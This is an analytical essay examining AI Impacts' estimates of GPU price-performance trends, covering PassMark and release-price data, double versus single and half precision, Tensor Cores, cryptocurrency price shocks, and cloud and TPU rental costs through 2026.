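AI Impacts could not easily tell where the prices came from. According to a December 2024 copy of *Price Performance*, PassMark divides a card's graphics score by the lowest price among its affiliated retailers and reviews the prices daily. If it did the same in earlier years, the lists reflect the lowest prices at those retailers at the time, and a card from 2010 could appear on the 2013 list because its price had fallen. AI Impacts thought such lists were unlikely to contain mostly old, nearly useless cards, since people evidently found them worth keeping.

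The group did not use the highest values in each list because it suspected they came from errors or from cards that happened to do well on this one test. These values came and went between copies of the list, whereas a real advance in hardware should still be on sale a year later. In similar PassMark data for CPUs, the high values also dropped sharply at one point, probably because the company had changed the benchmark.

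The first reason is weaker than it looks, because real bargains can disappear too. Retailers run out of discounted stock, and demand can push prices up. In the winter of 2013–14, cryptocurrency miners bought so many of AMD's R9 200 cards that prices rose to as much as 164% above the recommended price. If price-performance grows tenfold every 12 years, an increase of that size would cancel five years of progress. Still, a brief clearance price is of little use to someone planning a large purchase, which is a good reason to leave out the top entries even if they were genuine.

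AI Impacts used the 95th percentile of each list as a proxy for the cheapest real hardware. On a list of 50, this is roughly the third-best card, so the result at each date depends on one or two cards. The values fitted an exponential trend well, doubling every 3.7 years, or growing tenfold about every 12 years. At that rate, performance per dollar roughly tripled over the six years.

The second dataset's result of 12 years falls within the range from the first, even though the two use different prices and different measures of speed. This makes it less likely that inflated peak figures or outdated launch prices caused the slow rate. But both datasets cover largely the same kind of hardware, so their agreement is not evidence about price-performance in other kinds.

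A graphics score also depends on more than arithmetic speed. For Nvidia's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while single-precision speed doubled every 1.7 years. If gaming cards followed a similar pattern, a benchmark that needs fast memory would improve more slowly than peak FLOPS.

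### Setting aside double precision

AI Impacts also collected double-precision figures for the processors in the first dataset. On that measure, price-performance had become markedly worse over five years. The group disregarded this result because it believed makers generally did not design GPUs for double precision. Many of the processors could not do it at all, and others did it up to 32 times more slowly than single precision. AI Impacts guessed that makers were trading double-precision performance for single-precision performance.

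Excluding double precision matters a great deal, because including it would have shown no growth instead of slower growth. The evidence mostly supports the exclusion. Sun and colleagues found that gaming GPUs usually had 32 single-precision units for every double-precision unit, while GPUs for scientific computing had two. They attributed the difference to the markets each was designed for, and noted that the ratio varied even within a product series. For example, AMD's R9 280X ran double precision at a quarter of its single-precision speed, while the R7 260X, from the same series and season, ran it at a sixteenth.

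Changes in the ratio of double-precision to single-precision speed can account for the whole standstill in double-precision performance per dollar among AMD's best-value cards. The HD 4770 ran double precision at a fifth of its single-precision speed in 2009, and the RX 580 ran it at a sixteenth in 2017. Single-precision performance per dollar rose by a factor of 3.3 over those years while the ratio fell by a factor of 3.2, so double-precision performance per dollar was about 1.8 GFLOPS in both years. It had reached 2.9 GFLOPS with the R9 280X in 2013, and the fall after that matches the decline that AI Impacts saw.

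Double-precision speed kept improving in chips built for it, but more slowly than single-precision speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that it doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years in Nvidia's datacenter line, which scientists bought for double-precision work, and concludes that double-precision units became a lower priority there too. Launch prices doubled about every five years. If that applies to the chips at the slow end of the range, their double-precision speed per dollar doubled only about every 15 years. AI Impacts was right that double precision was a poor guide to GPUs in general, but double-precision speed per dollar may have improved slowly even in chips built for it.

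Excluding double precision also has a drawback. If chip makers cut double-precision circuits and used the space for single precision, part of the measured gain came from that one-time change. The single-precision trend would then be correct for buyers who need only single precision, but would slightly overstate how fast the underlying technology was improving.

### Inferring a slowdown from different series

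Neither dataset shows a slowdown between 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts noted that the best value in the first dataset had not improved for almost a year, but similar pauses were common earlier. The PassMark trend was steady up to early 2017. AMD's cards improved faster in later years. At their 2009 to 2013 rate, a tenfold gain would take about 22 years, compared with about 11 years at their 2013 to 2017 rate.

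The case for a slowdown therefore depends on comparing these graphics cards with AI Impacts' four-year norm, which comes mostly from whole computers rated in MIPS. AI Impacts acknowledged that the different measures might explain the different rates, though Grace thought they probably did not.

Two of the differences are small and can be estimated. By the conversion that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted, a tenfold gain every four years in MIPS is equivalent to one about every 4.5 years in FLOPS. Nordhaus and the Wikipedia table of GFLOPS costs adjusted for inflation, but AI Impacts does not mention doing so for the 2017 data. If the 2017 prices are nominal, adjusting for inflation of 2% a year would shorten the tenfold time from 12 years to about 10.9. With both corrections, recent growth is still about 2.4 times slower than the norm, instead of three times.

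The switch from whole machines to graphics cards is harder to correct for. In the Wikipedia table, the cheapest GFLOPS in March 2011 cost $1.80, on a cluster of gaming hardware. But AMD had been selling the HD 4770, at 11 cents per GFLOPS of peak performance, since 2009. Measured from the $1.80 cluster to the RX 580, which cost 3.4 cents per GFLOPS in 2017, the price fell tenfold about every 3.5 years, with no slowdown, while measuring from the HD 4770 gives about 15 years. Comparing the two cards is sounder, but the HD 4770's price also means that the old series may have missed years when graphics cards were already far cheaper.

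Grace had noticed a similar mismatch. Although progress seemed slower, the new prices were often much lower than past trends would predict, and sometimes higher. The records of past trends also disagreed with one another. Grace suggested that the group might have converted badly between measures or missed a period of faster growth. The burst in AMD's cards between 2007 and 2009 could be that period.

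Data on power use give some independent support for slow growth. Sun and colleagues found that GPU speed per watt doubled about every three to four years, close to the PassMark doubling time of 3.7 years. Makers had also raised speed by letting their largest cards use more power, but the limits of air and water cooling made this difficult once those cards reached about 300 watts, around 2010 to 2012. Power can only be part of the explanation, because the best-value cards, such as the 80-watt HD 4770 and the 185-watt RX 580, were well below that limit.

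### Errors that look plausible

Grace called the work a "cursed investigation", in which resolving one error usually led to several more. On the published page, AI Impacts warned that the remaining mistakes were likely to be ones that produce believable results. The group had made progress by getting an unbelievable result and then searching for the mistake, and people don't search as hard when a result looks reasonable. It knew of no good remedy except to tell readers about the problem and invite them to check.

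The direction of this bias is unclear. If the researchers expected the usual tenfold gain every four years, they would have looked hardest for errors when growth seemed slow, and the remaining errors would tend to hide a slowdown. But once one dataset had produced a tenfold time of 10 to 16 years, they would have found a similar result from the other believable and checked it less carefully. The agreement between the two datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had analysed them without seeing each other's results. Grace concluded only that the price-performance trend "tentatively looks slower than usual".

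## The 2020 study of GPU prices

In March 2020, AI Impacts published a larger study by Asya Bergal, who used tens of thousands of shop prices and tracked three kinds of arithmetic separately. Bergal concluded that the price of a given speed had been falling tenfold every 17 years in single precision, every 10 years in half precision, and every 5 years for half-precision fused multiply-adds, the operation Tensor Cores perform. The single-precision rate is slower than any rate in the 2017 range of 10 to 16 years. The rate for fused multiply-adds is close to the four-year norm, so that operation showed hardly any slowdown.

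### Two sets of prices

Bergal compiled the first set of prices by hand. It contains release prices (the makers' recommended prices at launch) for cards on Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for others found by searching for "popular GPUs" and "popular deep learning GPUs". The single-precision trend runs from November 2007 to January 2020. The few earlier prices appeared to fall steeply before late 2007, but Bergal attributed this to missing data and left that period out.

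The second set contains active prices, which are the prices at which shops and resellers offered the cards at later dates. Bergal collected 38,138 of these for 352 GPUs from PassMark's website, covering March 2011 to January 2020. They seemed to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Bergal then matched each card by name to its peak performance in TechPowerUp, an online database of graphics hardware. When a PassMark name could refer to two cards, Bergal usually assumed the weaker or earlier one. None of these ambiguous cards was ever the cheapest per FLOPS, so they probably had little effect on the trend. However, assuming a lower speed could itself have kept one of them from ranking as the cheapest.

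Bergal converted both sets to 2019 dollars using the US consumer price index. The speeds are all theoretical peaks, and the prices exclude electricity and other running costs.

A third set, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, was much bigger, with 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs between 2013 and 2018. Some were plainly wrong, such as very low prices for FirePro S7150 cards in 2014, two years before that card came out. Bergal therefore used the Kaggle data only as a check. PassMark's prices looked roughly like a subset of Kaggle's, as one would expect if the price-comparison sites behind the Kaggle data covered the same shops. This is some evidence that PassMark's prices were real, but little evidence about prices elsewhere.

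### From raw prices to a tenfold time

PassMark's data include brief periods when a card was unusually cheap. Bergal looked at some of these and concluded that they came from sales of single cards or small batches, which would not affect AI progress. To remove them, Bergal divided the record into 10-day windows, or 30-day windows for half precision, which had less data, and dropped the lowest 5% of prices per FLOPS in each. Bergal then took the lowest remaining price in each window, a series called the running minimum, fitted an exponential trend, and used the bootstrap to get a 95% confidence interval.

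The PassMark data average about 118 prices per 10-day window, so the 5% cut removes around six of them. Several of these may be for the same card, because the cut applies to individual prices rather than card models.

The following invented example has four windows, a year apart, each with 20 prices in cents per GFLOPS. The 5% cut therefore removes one price per window.

| Year | Cheapest price (dropped) | Next cheapest (kept) | Base-10 logarithm of kept price |
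| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.813 |

The best-fitting line through the logarithms falls by 0.067 a year, which means prices fell by 14.3% a year, or tenfold in 14.9 years. A line through the excluded prices would give a tenfold fall in about 60 years, mainly because of the unusually low 6-cent price in year 0.

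The bootstrap draws four windows at random from the four in the table, allowing repeats, and fits a new line to them. Drawing years 0, 0, 2 and 3 gives a tenfold time of 15.2 years, while drawing years 1, 1, 2 and 2 gives 9.2 years.

Bergal's results, as tenfold times in years, were:

| Operation | Release prices | Active prices | 95% interval for active prices | Active prices to the end of 2016 |
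| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | 16 |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 | 8 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | No estimate |

The half-precision series start in late 2014 for release prices and January 2015 for active prices. The study's summary rounds the time for a tenfold improvement in fused multiply-adds from 4.5 years up to 5. Over ten years, this rounding reduces the projected improvement from 167-fold to 100-fold.

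The narrow single-precision interval reflects only the scatter around one trend line from one source. A card's price in one window is also usually close to its price in the next, so the 320 or so windows contain much less information than 320 independent measurements would. Bergal's other estimates fall outside the interval: 13.5 years from release prices since 2011, about 12 from the Kaggle data alone, and about 16 from the Kaggle and PassMark data together.

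Bergal also assumed that prices fell exponentially, because earlier progress had been exponential. A straight line fitted the active prices relatively well too, and prices fell only about 3.3-fold over the period, which is too little to distinguish the two shapes reliably.

### Why active prices fell more slowly

Bergal preferred active prices because a card's release price stays fixed while the card gets cheaper. In March 2011, the cheapest single-precision computing in the PassMark data came from AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which cost $184.90, down from $259 at launch. Bergal checked that this price was not an error and found that it had dropped quickly and then stayed below $200.

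Such discounts can explain most of the gap between 17 years and 12.5. About a year of it comes from the different starting dates, since release prices give 13.5 years when the data start in 2011. At the start of that year, the best release price was about 13.5 cents per GFLOPS and the best active price about 10 cents. (The study's notes give these figures in dollars per FLOPS, which must be a slip for dollars per million FLOPS, because otherwise a GFLOPS would have cost $100,000.) At the estimated rates, release prices would have fallen 4.5-fold by January 2020 and active prices 3.3-fold. Both would then have been about 3 cents, which is also the lowest release price AI Impacts had found in 2017.

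In 2011, a buyer could beat the best launch price by about a quarter by choosing a discounted older card. By 2020 that advantage seems to have disappeared. The 17-year figure fairly describes what shoppers experienced, but part of it reflects shrinking discounts. For hardware at launch prices, 13.5 years is a better estimate.

Release prices have a weakness too, because the best value improves in steps. It did not improve between early 2009 and 2011, or between 2017 and January 2020. Measuring from the end of the first pause to the start of the second gives a tenfold improvement about every 10 years, while including both pauses gives one about every 17 years. Bergal noted that the second pause might not mean the trend was slowing, because progress had resumed after the first.

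### The cryptocurrency price rise

The cheapest active prices rose in 2017, which Bergal attributed to demand from cryptocurrency miners, who use GPUs for the calculations that earn them coins. Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect* (2018) describes two shortages. In the summer of 2017, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum bought so many mid-range and high-end cards that some prices doubled. A second shortage in early 2018 affected the whole market.

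TechSpot's *Why Building a Gaming PC Right Now Is a Bad Idea* (2018) gives typical US asking prices, which show that prices rose far more for some cards than for others. TechSpot also blamed the increases on expensive memory and a surge of new gamers in China.

| Card | List price | April 2017 | November 2017 | 15 January 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia GTX 1050 Ti | $140 | $150 | $160 | $190 |
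| Nvidia GTX 1070 | $380 | $420 | $470 | $890 |
| AMD RX 570 | $170 | $190 | $250 | $540 |
| AMD RX 580 (8 GB) | $230 | $260 | $310 | $660 |

At $660, the RX 580 cost about 11.4 cents per GFLOPS, which was worse value than the best card on sale in early 2011. The running minimum probably rose less than the RX 580's price did, because another card becomes the minimum when the cheapest one gets expensive.

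To check whether miners had caused the slow trend, Bergal refitted the single-precision line using only data up to the end of 2016, because a price rise near the end of a record flattens the fitted line. The tenfold time was 16 years instead of 17, so the 2017 price rise was not the main cause. Miners had also pushed up the price of AMD's cards in the winter of 2013–14, but that was almost exactly in the middle of the shorter period, where a temporary rise has little effect on the slope.

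The same test is unreliable for half precision because the study gives inconsistent figures for the period before prices rose, a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold time of 8 years. If the 8-year figure is correct, improvement slowed slightly after 2016, since the tenfold time over the whole period was 10 years. If the 14% figure is correct, the tenfold time before the rise was about 15 years, and price-performance improved faster afterwards despite demand from miners. Bergal concluded that the trends before the rise were similar to the overall trends, which is true for half precision only if the 8-year figure is correct. The study gives no separate estimate for fused multiply-adds, and Nvidia only introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, the year prices rose.

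Price shocks have continued since the study. Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025* (2026) reports that GPU prices rose by an average of 15% in about four months, and TechRadar's *Absurd GPU pricing update* (2026) attributes the increase to memory shortages. If prices normally fall 13% a year, a 15% rise cancels about a year of decline.

### How one set of chips gives three rates

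A card costs the same whatever precision the buyer uses. If the same cards are the best value at every precision, the price-performance trends can differ only because makers raised speed at some precisions faster than at others. Makers can do this by giving one kind of arithmetic more of the chip's limited space.

Half precision needs much less of that space. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the area of each circuit in an older manufacturing process. A 32-bit multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640. For adders, the figures are 4,184 and 1,360. About four half-precision multiplier-adder pairs therefore fit in the space of one single-precision pair.

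Tensor Cores also reduce the overhead of each calculation. Before a chip can do arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules of energy, 20 times as much as a half-precision fused multiply-add. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, so it does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

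The effect is clear from two of Nvidia's datacenter chips, the V100 of 2017 and the A100 of 2020. According to *tcFFT* (2021), a paper on using Tensor Cores for Fourier transforms, peak single-precision speed rose from 15.7 to 19.5 trillion FLOPS between them, an increase of 24%. Peak half-precision speed on the Tensor Cores rose from 125 to 312 trillion, a factor of 2.5. If the two chips had cost the same, price-performance growing at those rates would increase tenfold in about 32 years at single precision and in under 8 years on the Tensor Cores.

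### A one-time gain or lasting progress

Bergal suggested that half precision might have been "catching up" as makers gave it more of the chip, in which case its faster trend would not reflect more fundamental progress. The size of the gains supports this. Over the five years from January 2015, a price that falls tenfold in 10 years ends up 1.6 times lower than one that falls tenfold in 17 years. A doubling of half-precision speed relative to single precision would more than account for that difference. In *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision*, Markidis, Chien and Laure (2018) found that half precision was slightly more than twice as fast as single precision on the V100.

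For fused multiply-adds, a tenfold time of 4.5 years rather than 17 makes a difference of a factor of 6.6 over five years. In Bergal's charts, certain cards with Tensor Cores appeared to be about half an order of magnitude (roughly three times) better value than earlier cards. Combined with the doubling from half precision, that gives a factor of about six, so these two design changes could account for nearly the whole difference.

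Dally also attributes little of the gain over a longer period to manufacturing. He says that a single Nvidia chip became about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in ten years. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of 16, complex instructions such as those for Tensor Cores 12.5, skipping zeros 2, and better manufacturing 2.5. At 2.5-fold per decade, a tenfold gain from manufacturing alone would take 25 years. These figures don't account for changes in the price of each chip.

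Even so, chipmakers can repeat this kind of gain for some time. The gain from number formats reaches 32-fold in a later version of the same breakdown, from the National Academies, because newer chips can use 4-bit numbers. But a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calls it implausible that number formats will keep shrinking.

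In 2020, Nvidia extended Tensor Cores to a format for 32-bit work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* counts these operations as single precision and finds that, for datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025, speed per dollar grew 31% a year at single precision and 41% at half precision. At those rates, tenfold growth takes about 8.5 years at single precision and 6.7 at half precision, a much smaller gap than Bergal found. The large gap in the 2020 study may therefore partly reflect its end date, since half precision had Tensor Cores by then and single precision did not.

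The one-time gain from Tensor Cores still matters to anyone buying hardware for machine learning. Neural networks often work well at half precision, and matrix multiplication takes up much of their running time, so Tensor Cores can make them cheaper to run even if transistors cost the same as before. The half-precision trends are therefore more relevant to the cost of AI over those five years. They are a poor basis for extrapolation, because a tenfold gain every 4.5 years would require another change as large as Tensor Cores every few years.

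Peak figures also overstate what users gained. Markidis and colleagues got at most 83 trillion FLOPS from the V100's Tensor Cores, two thirds of the advertised peak and seven times the chip's single-precision speed. One program for multiplying batches of matrices reached only 4 trillion. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports that the gain in practice did not match the Tensor Cores' theoretical speed, and uses speed-ups measured on neural networks instead of the peak figures. If users got only half the improvement that the peak figures imply, the tenfold time for fused multiply-adds would be 6.2 years instead of 4.5.

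Epoch AI questioned the fused multiply-add estimate for a different reason: it seemed to come from only nine data points. Those nine are probably release prices, because five years of active prices in 30-day windows would give about 60 minimums. But most of those minimums probably come from a few GPU models, so the active prices are not much stronger evidence.

In Epoch AI's data, half-precision and single-precision price-performance improved at similar rates. Its half-precision estimate is based on only 91 GPUs, and the 95% interval for the time a tenfold gain takes runs from 5.6 to 12 years, which includes Bergal's 10. Epoch AI also quotes Bergal's three results as 14.7, 10.0 and 6.1 years. The 14.7 and 6.1 figures don't match any estimate in Bergal's study, so readers who rely on Epoch AI's table will think Bergal found a faster single-precision trend than the study reports.

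### Gaps in the price data

The preferred estimates all depend on price records from one company, PassMark. Bergal suspected that PassMark used only the American versions of the three shopping sites, though regional differences seemed unlikely to change the overall trend. It was unclear whether PassMark recorded prices at irregular times or only when they changed substantially. In the second case, volatile periods would contribute too many prices. Using one minimum per window limits this effect, because a window with hundreds of prices counts no more than a window with fifty.

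None of the sources recorded how many cards were available at each price. The 5% cut removes the most extreme bargains, but the price just above the cut may also have applied to only a few cards.

Large buyers often don't pay the public price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that companies and distributors negotiate bulk deals for datacenter chips, and calls the chips' launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion". A constant bulk discount would not change the trend, but a growing one would make price-performance improve faster. If large buyers had paid full price in 2011 and 30% less than the public price by 2020, the time for their price-performance to improve tenfold would have been about 13 years instead of 17.

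Bergal could not find prices and speeds for many popular GPUs, and suspected that many more were missing from the list of release prices. To check the lowest figure, $0.03 per GFLOPS at single precision, AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group who could find a cheaper GPU. The group had about 750 members, many of them interested in computers, and nobody had claimed the money after two months. This is modest evidence that the lowest price at the end of the period was right, but it doesn't test the prices for earlier years. If the data missed a cheaper GPU from those years, prices fell even more slowly than Bergal estimated.

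## Purchase prices, rental prices and the unexplained gap between them

Besides measuring trends, AI Impacts recorded what a given speed cost at particular moments. It collected prices for several kinds of hardware in April 2015 and November 2017, and added Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a machine-learning chip that customers rent, in February 2018. The results, in dollars per GFLOPS, were:

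| Type of hardware | April 2015 | November 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 3.22–4.17, including a CPU | 0.03–0.30 (single precision), 0.30–0.80 (double precision) |
| CPUs | 11–354 | 0.71 |
| Supercomputers | 5.51–95 | 2.94 |
| Cloud server, three years' rent | 160–316 | 158 |
| Google TPU, three years' rent | No estimate | 0.95 (February 2018) |

For the 2015 column, AI Impacts divided prices by benchmark speeds. For GPUs in 2017, it used peak speeds, which put the cheapest card at $0.03. It extended the range to $0.30 because peak speeds might be up to ten times too high. The headline range on the 2017 page goes up to $3 because AI Impacts kept its 2015 estimate as the upper limit. The hourly version of that range is ten times too low.

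The CPU price fell almost sixteenfold between the two snapshots, far more than two and a half years of progress could explain. AI Impacts did not trust the 2017 figure, which came from a version of Geekbench that gives high speeds.

The 2015 research also found a possible error in the long-run baseline, Muehlhauser and Rieber's series. An Intel Core i5-4430 cost $175 for 15.7 GFLOPS, or about $11 per GFLOPS. The series uses the same chip as its 2014 point, apparently at a price of $48, which AI Impacts suspected was a mistake. If so, that point overstates price-performance by a factor of 3.6. Correcting it alone could lengthen the time the series gives for price-performance to grow tenfold, based on data since 2000, from 4.0 years to about 4.8.

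### Why the GPU prices differ up to a hundredfold

The 2017 GPU estimate is 10 to 100 times lower than the 2015 one. Even at the old rate of tenfold every four years, prices would have fallen only about fourfold between the two estimates. AI Impacts did not believe that hardware had improved nearly enough to explain the gap, which it attributed to "error and noise". While the cause was unknown, it considered that its 2017 estimate might be the wrong one.

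Later evidence suggested that the 2015 figure was too high. In January 2018, AI Impacts added a note to its 2015 prices saying that GPU prices seemed to have been below $1 per GFLOPS since 2008. The Wikipedia table that AI Impacts reproduced includes a complete computer at $0.08 per GFLOPS in January 2015, three months before AI Impacts' own search found nothing below about $3. The computer's price includes its CPU, so the cost of a CPU can't be the main explanation for the difference.

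AI Impacts knew that the measurements were not entirely comparable but did not expect this to make such a large difference. Several differences between the measurements might together explain the gap. The 2015 speeds came from LINPACK or from DGEMM, the matrix multiplication that LINPACK relies on, and both tests use double precision. Gaming cards are much slower at double precision. For example, a $3,000 computer from 2012 with four AMD cards, listed in the Wikipedia table, cost $0.19 per GFLOPS at single precision and $0.75 at double precision.

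In AI Impacts' 2017 table, the lowest double-precision price was $0.30 to $0.80, at least ten times the lowest single-precision price, although the text of the same page describes the two as similar. The double-precision price differs from the 2015 price by a factor of roughly four to eleven, or two to five if GPUs reach about half their peak speed on benchmarks.

The rest of the gap could come from the CPUs in the 2015 prices and from the choice of cards. Professional cards cost far more than gaming cards for the same speed. In October 2017, ServeTheHome's *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100* estimated that a server with eight of Nvidia's V100 datacenter chips cost just under $160,000. At 7.8 trillion double-precision FLOPS per chip, that is about $2.56 per GFLOPS, even at peak speed. So $3 per GFLOPS is believable for measured double-precision speed on professional hardware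 in 2015, and so is $0.03 for the single-precision peak of a gaming card in 2017. This inference depends on which cards AI Impacts priced in 2015.

The same differences probably explain why supercomputers looked so expensive. For *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017), AI Impacts found prices for nine of the ten fastest machines, mostly from sources it considered less credible than the performance data. The best value was China's Sunway TaihuLight, at $2.94 per GFLOPS on LINPACK, about a hundred times the price of certain GPUs per GFLOPS of peak performance. AI Impacts did not know why. But LINPACK's use of double precision accounts for about a factor of ten of that gap, and a supercomputer's price also covers its memory, network and the rest of the machine.

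The best supercomputer price had roughly halved in four to five years, which AI Impacts converted to a tenfold fall in 13 to 17 years. This resembles the slow GPU trends, but nine machines are too few to give a reliable slope, and the fastest machines are not always the best value. In 2015, AI Impacts had projected a price of $2.39 for a supercomputer then under construction, which is lower than the best price in the 2017 list.

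An error in the price level can leave the trend unchanged, as with Nordhaus's mislabelled axis. The 2017 estimate of a tenfold fall in price every 10 to 16 years would stay the same if every price were off by the same factor, even a factor of 100, but it would change if the error grew or shrank over the years.

Treating the two snapshots as a trend would be a serious mistake. A line from $3 in April 2015 to $0.03 in November 2017 implies that prices fell tenfold every 1.3 years, faster than any rate in the record. The price level also affects forecasts of when a given amount of computing will become affordable. A hundredfold error in the price shifts that date by 8 years at the old norm of a tenfold fall every 4 years, but by 24 years if prices fall tenfold every 12 years.

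### The price of a rented server

AI Impacts took its cloud prices from Amazon, which rented out a server called the c4.8xlarge. In October 2017 it cost $0.621 an hour for customers who paid for three years in advance. One user had reported a speed of 97.5 GFLOPS for it on Geekbench's DGEMM test in 2015. Over the 26,280 hours in three years, the calculation is:

$0.621 × 26,280 hours = $16,320

$16,320 / 97.5 GFLOPS = $167 per GFLOPS

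AI Impacts' table has $158 because the group rounded the hourly price to $0.006 per GFLOPS before multiplying.

The 2015 and 2017 cloud prices of $160 and $158 are not directly comparable, because the $160 was a guess at what cheaper providers charged. Amazon's price for the c4.8xlarge in 2015 was $1.17 an hour, or $316 per GFLOPS over three years. The rent for this server fell 47% in two and a half years, which is equivalent to a tenfold fall in about nine years. AI Impacts used the same 2015 speed for both dates, so this rate excludes any change in the hardware Amazon rented out under that name.

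AI Impacts concluded that cloud computing cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as GPUs. It thought rent must cover some costs besides hardware, but that these could not explain such a large gap. Much of the gap comes from comparing the benchmark result of a server without GPUs to the peak speed of a bare graphics card.

The Geekbench result was also low. Mohammadi and Bazhirov (2017), in *Comparative benchmarking of cloud computing vendors with High Performance Linpack*, measured the c4.8xlarge at 530 GFLOPS in its default configuration and 640 GFLOPS with hyper-threading (running two tasks at once on each core) switched off. These speeds are five to seven times the Geekbench figure and reduce the price to between $26 and $31. AI Impacts had allowed for an error of this size in its most optimistic estimate of about $8, which assumed that Geekbench was ten times too low and that the hardware had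 doubled in speed since 2015.

Amazon also began renting out V100s in October 2017, at $3.06 an hour each. With their prices, the gap can be split into steps:

| Hardware and form of payment | Measure of speed | Dollars per GFLOPS over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon c4.8xlarge, prepaid rent | Geekbench, double precision | 167 |
| Amazon c4.8xlarge, prepaid rent | LINPACK, double precision | 26–31 |
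| Amazon c4.8xlarge, prepaid rent | Peak, double precision | 20 |
| One V100, rented by the hour | Peak, single precision | 5.1 |
| Eight V100s, rent prepaid each year | Peak, single precision | 3.3 |
| Eight V100s, bought as a server | Peak, single precision | 1.3 |
| AMD RX 580 gaming card, bought | Peak, single precision | 0.034 |

Renting eight V100s for three years at the prepaid rate cost about 2.6 times as much as buying them. ServeTheHome gives the prepaid rent as $136,601 a year, or about $410,000 over three years if the price stayed the same, and the price of the server as $160,000. At the hourly rate, renting cost four times as much as buying. The rent included power, cooling and networking, while the purchase price did not. A bought V100 server cost 37 times as much per GFLOPS as the gaming card. Most of the gap between rented and bought GPUs in this table therefore comes from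 the kind of hardware, and only a small part from renting.

### The rented TPU

In February 2018, Google charged $6.50 an hour for a TPU with a peak of 180 trillion FLOPS. Three years' rent came to about $171,000, so AI Impacts calculated 1.05 GFLOPS per dollar, or $0.95 per GFLOPS. It concluded that the TPU was not competitive with the cheapest GPUs "or even the cheapest cloud computing". The cloud comparison contradicts its own table, which lists cloud computing at $158 per GFLOPS.

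Amazon's V100s make the conclusion more reasonable. Their Tensor Cores, which work at mixed precision, could reach 125 trillion FLOPS, so three years' rent came to $0.64 per GFLOPS. This may be the fairest comparison with Google's TPUs, because both chips were for machine learning and both prices were based on hourly rental and peak speed. But AI Impacts could not tell which precision Google's figure used, and it had heard rumours that TPUs were an especially cheap source of computing. It suggested that TPUs might be more efficient in applications that its usual measures of speed did not cover.

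Rental prices can also change without any change in the hardware. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, an undated copy of its price list, gives an example of a TPU at $4.50 an hour. If this was the same machine that cost $6.50 an hour in February 2018, its rental price fell from $0.95 to $0.66 per GFLOPS.

By 2026, Google was renting out a much faster TPU called Ironwood. Redress Compliance's *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good* lists it at $12.00 an hour on demand. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 42.5 billion billion FLOPS for a group of 9,216 chips, or about 4.6 million GFLOPS per chip. Three years' rent is about $0.07 per GFLOPS, a fourteenfold improvement on the 2018 price in about eight and a half years. However, the Ironwood figure is for 8-bit numbers. If the 2018 figure was for 16-bit numbers and Ironwood is half as fast with those,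 the improvement is sevenfold, which is a rate of tenfold in about ten years.

The largest customers may also pay far less than list prices. Redress Compliance cites an analyst's estimate that the AI company Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour for each Ironwood chip, less than a seventh of the on-demand price.

### The omitted costs

The purchase prices in the 2017 snapshot are for chips or cards alone. To estimate the omitted cost, AI Impacts compared a complete $30,000 server with its four processors, which cost $22,000. The server cost 36% more. The group expected this difference to be typical for purchases of that size and smaller for larger purchases.

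It estimated the share spent on electricity using an Intel Xeon processor that cost $5,190 and drew 527.8 watts. Over three years of continuous use, the processor would consume about 13,900 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $694 at 5 cents each, or 13% of the processor's price. The power figure is high for a single processor and may refer to a whole machine. The ratio was also 13% for the supercomputer Titan, whose electricity cost $500 an hour and hardware about $4,000 an hour.

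The server and electricity together add about 50% to the price of such a processor. That is small compared with a hundredfold discrepancy, and it would not change the trend if the percentage stayed constant.

Electricity makes up a much larger share of the cost of cheap gaming cards. The $199 RX 580 draws 185 watts, so running it continuously for three years at the same electricity price costs about $243, more than the card itself. Including electricity raises its price from 3.4 to 7.6 cents per GFLOPS. It also makes progress look slightly slower. Between the HD 4770 of 2009 and the RX 580 of 2017, the price of a given speed fell at a rate that would take about 15 years to produce a tenfold drop, or about 17 years with electricity included. Electricity would matter much less to a buyer who runs the card only a few hours a day.

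### GPU rents from 2023 to late 2026

Rental prices can change a lot while the hardware stays the same. According to Cheah's *$2 H100s*, rents for Nvidia's H100, a datacenter chip that became available in 2023, started at about $4.70 an hour and rose above $8 as AI start-ups competed for the chips. They had fallen to about $2.85 by early 2024, and by August some short rentals cost $1 to $2.

Cheah, whose company runs AI models for customers, attributed the fall to a glut. Chips ordered during the shortage were arriving late, and start-ups that had reserved more capacity than they needed were reselling it. Many companies had also stopped training models from scratch and were adapting free ones, which takes fewer chips.

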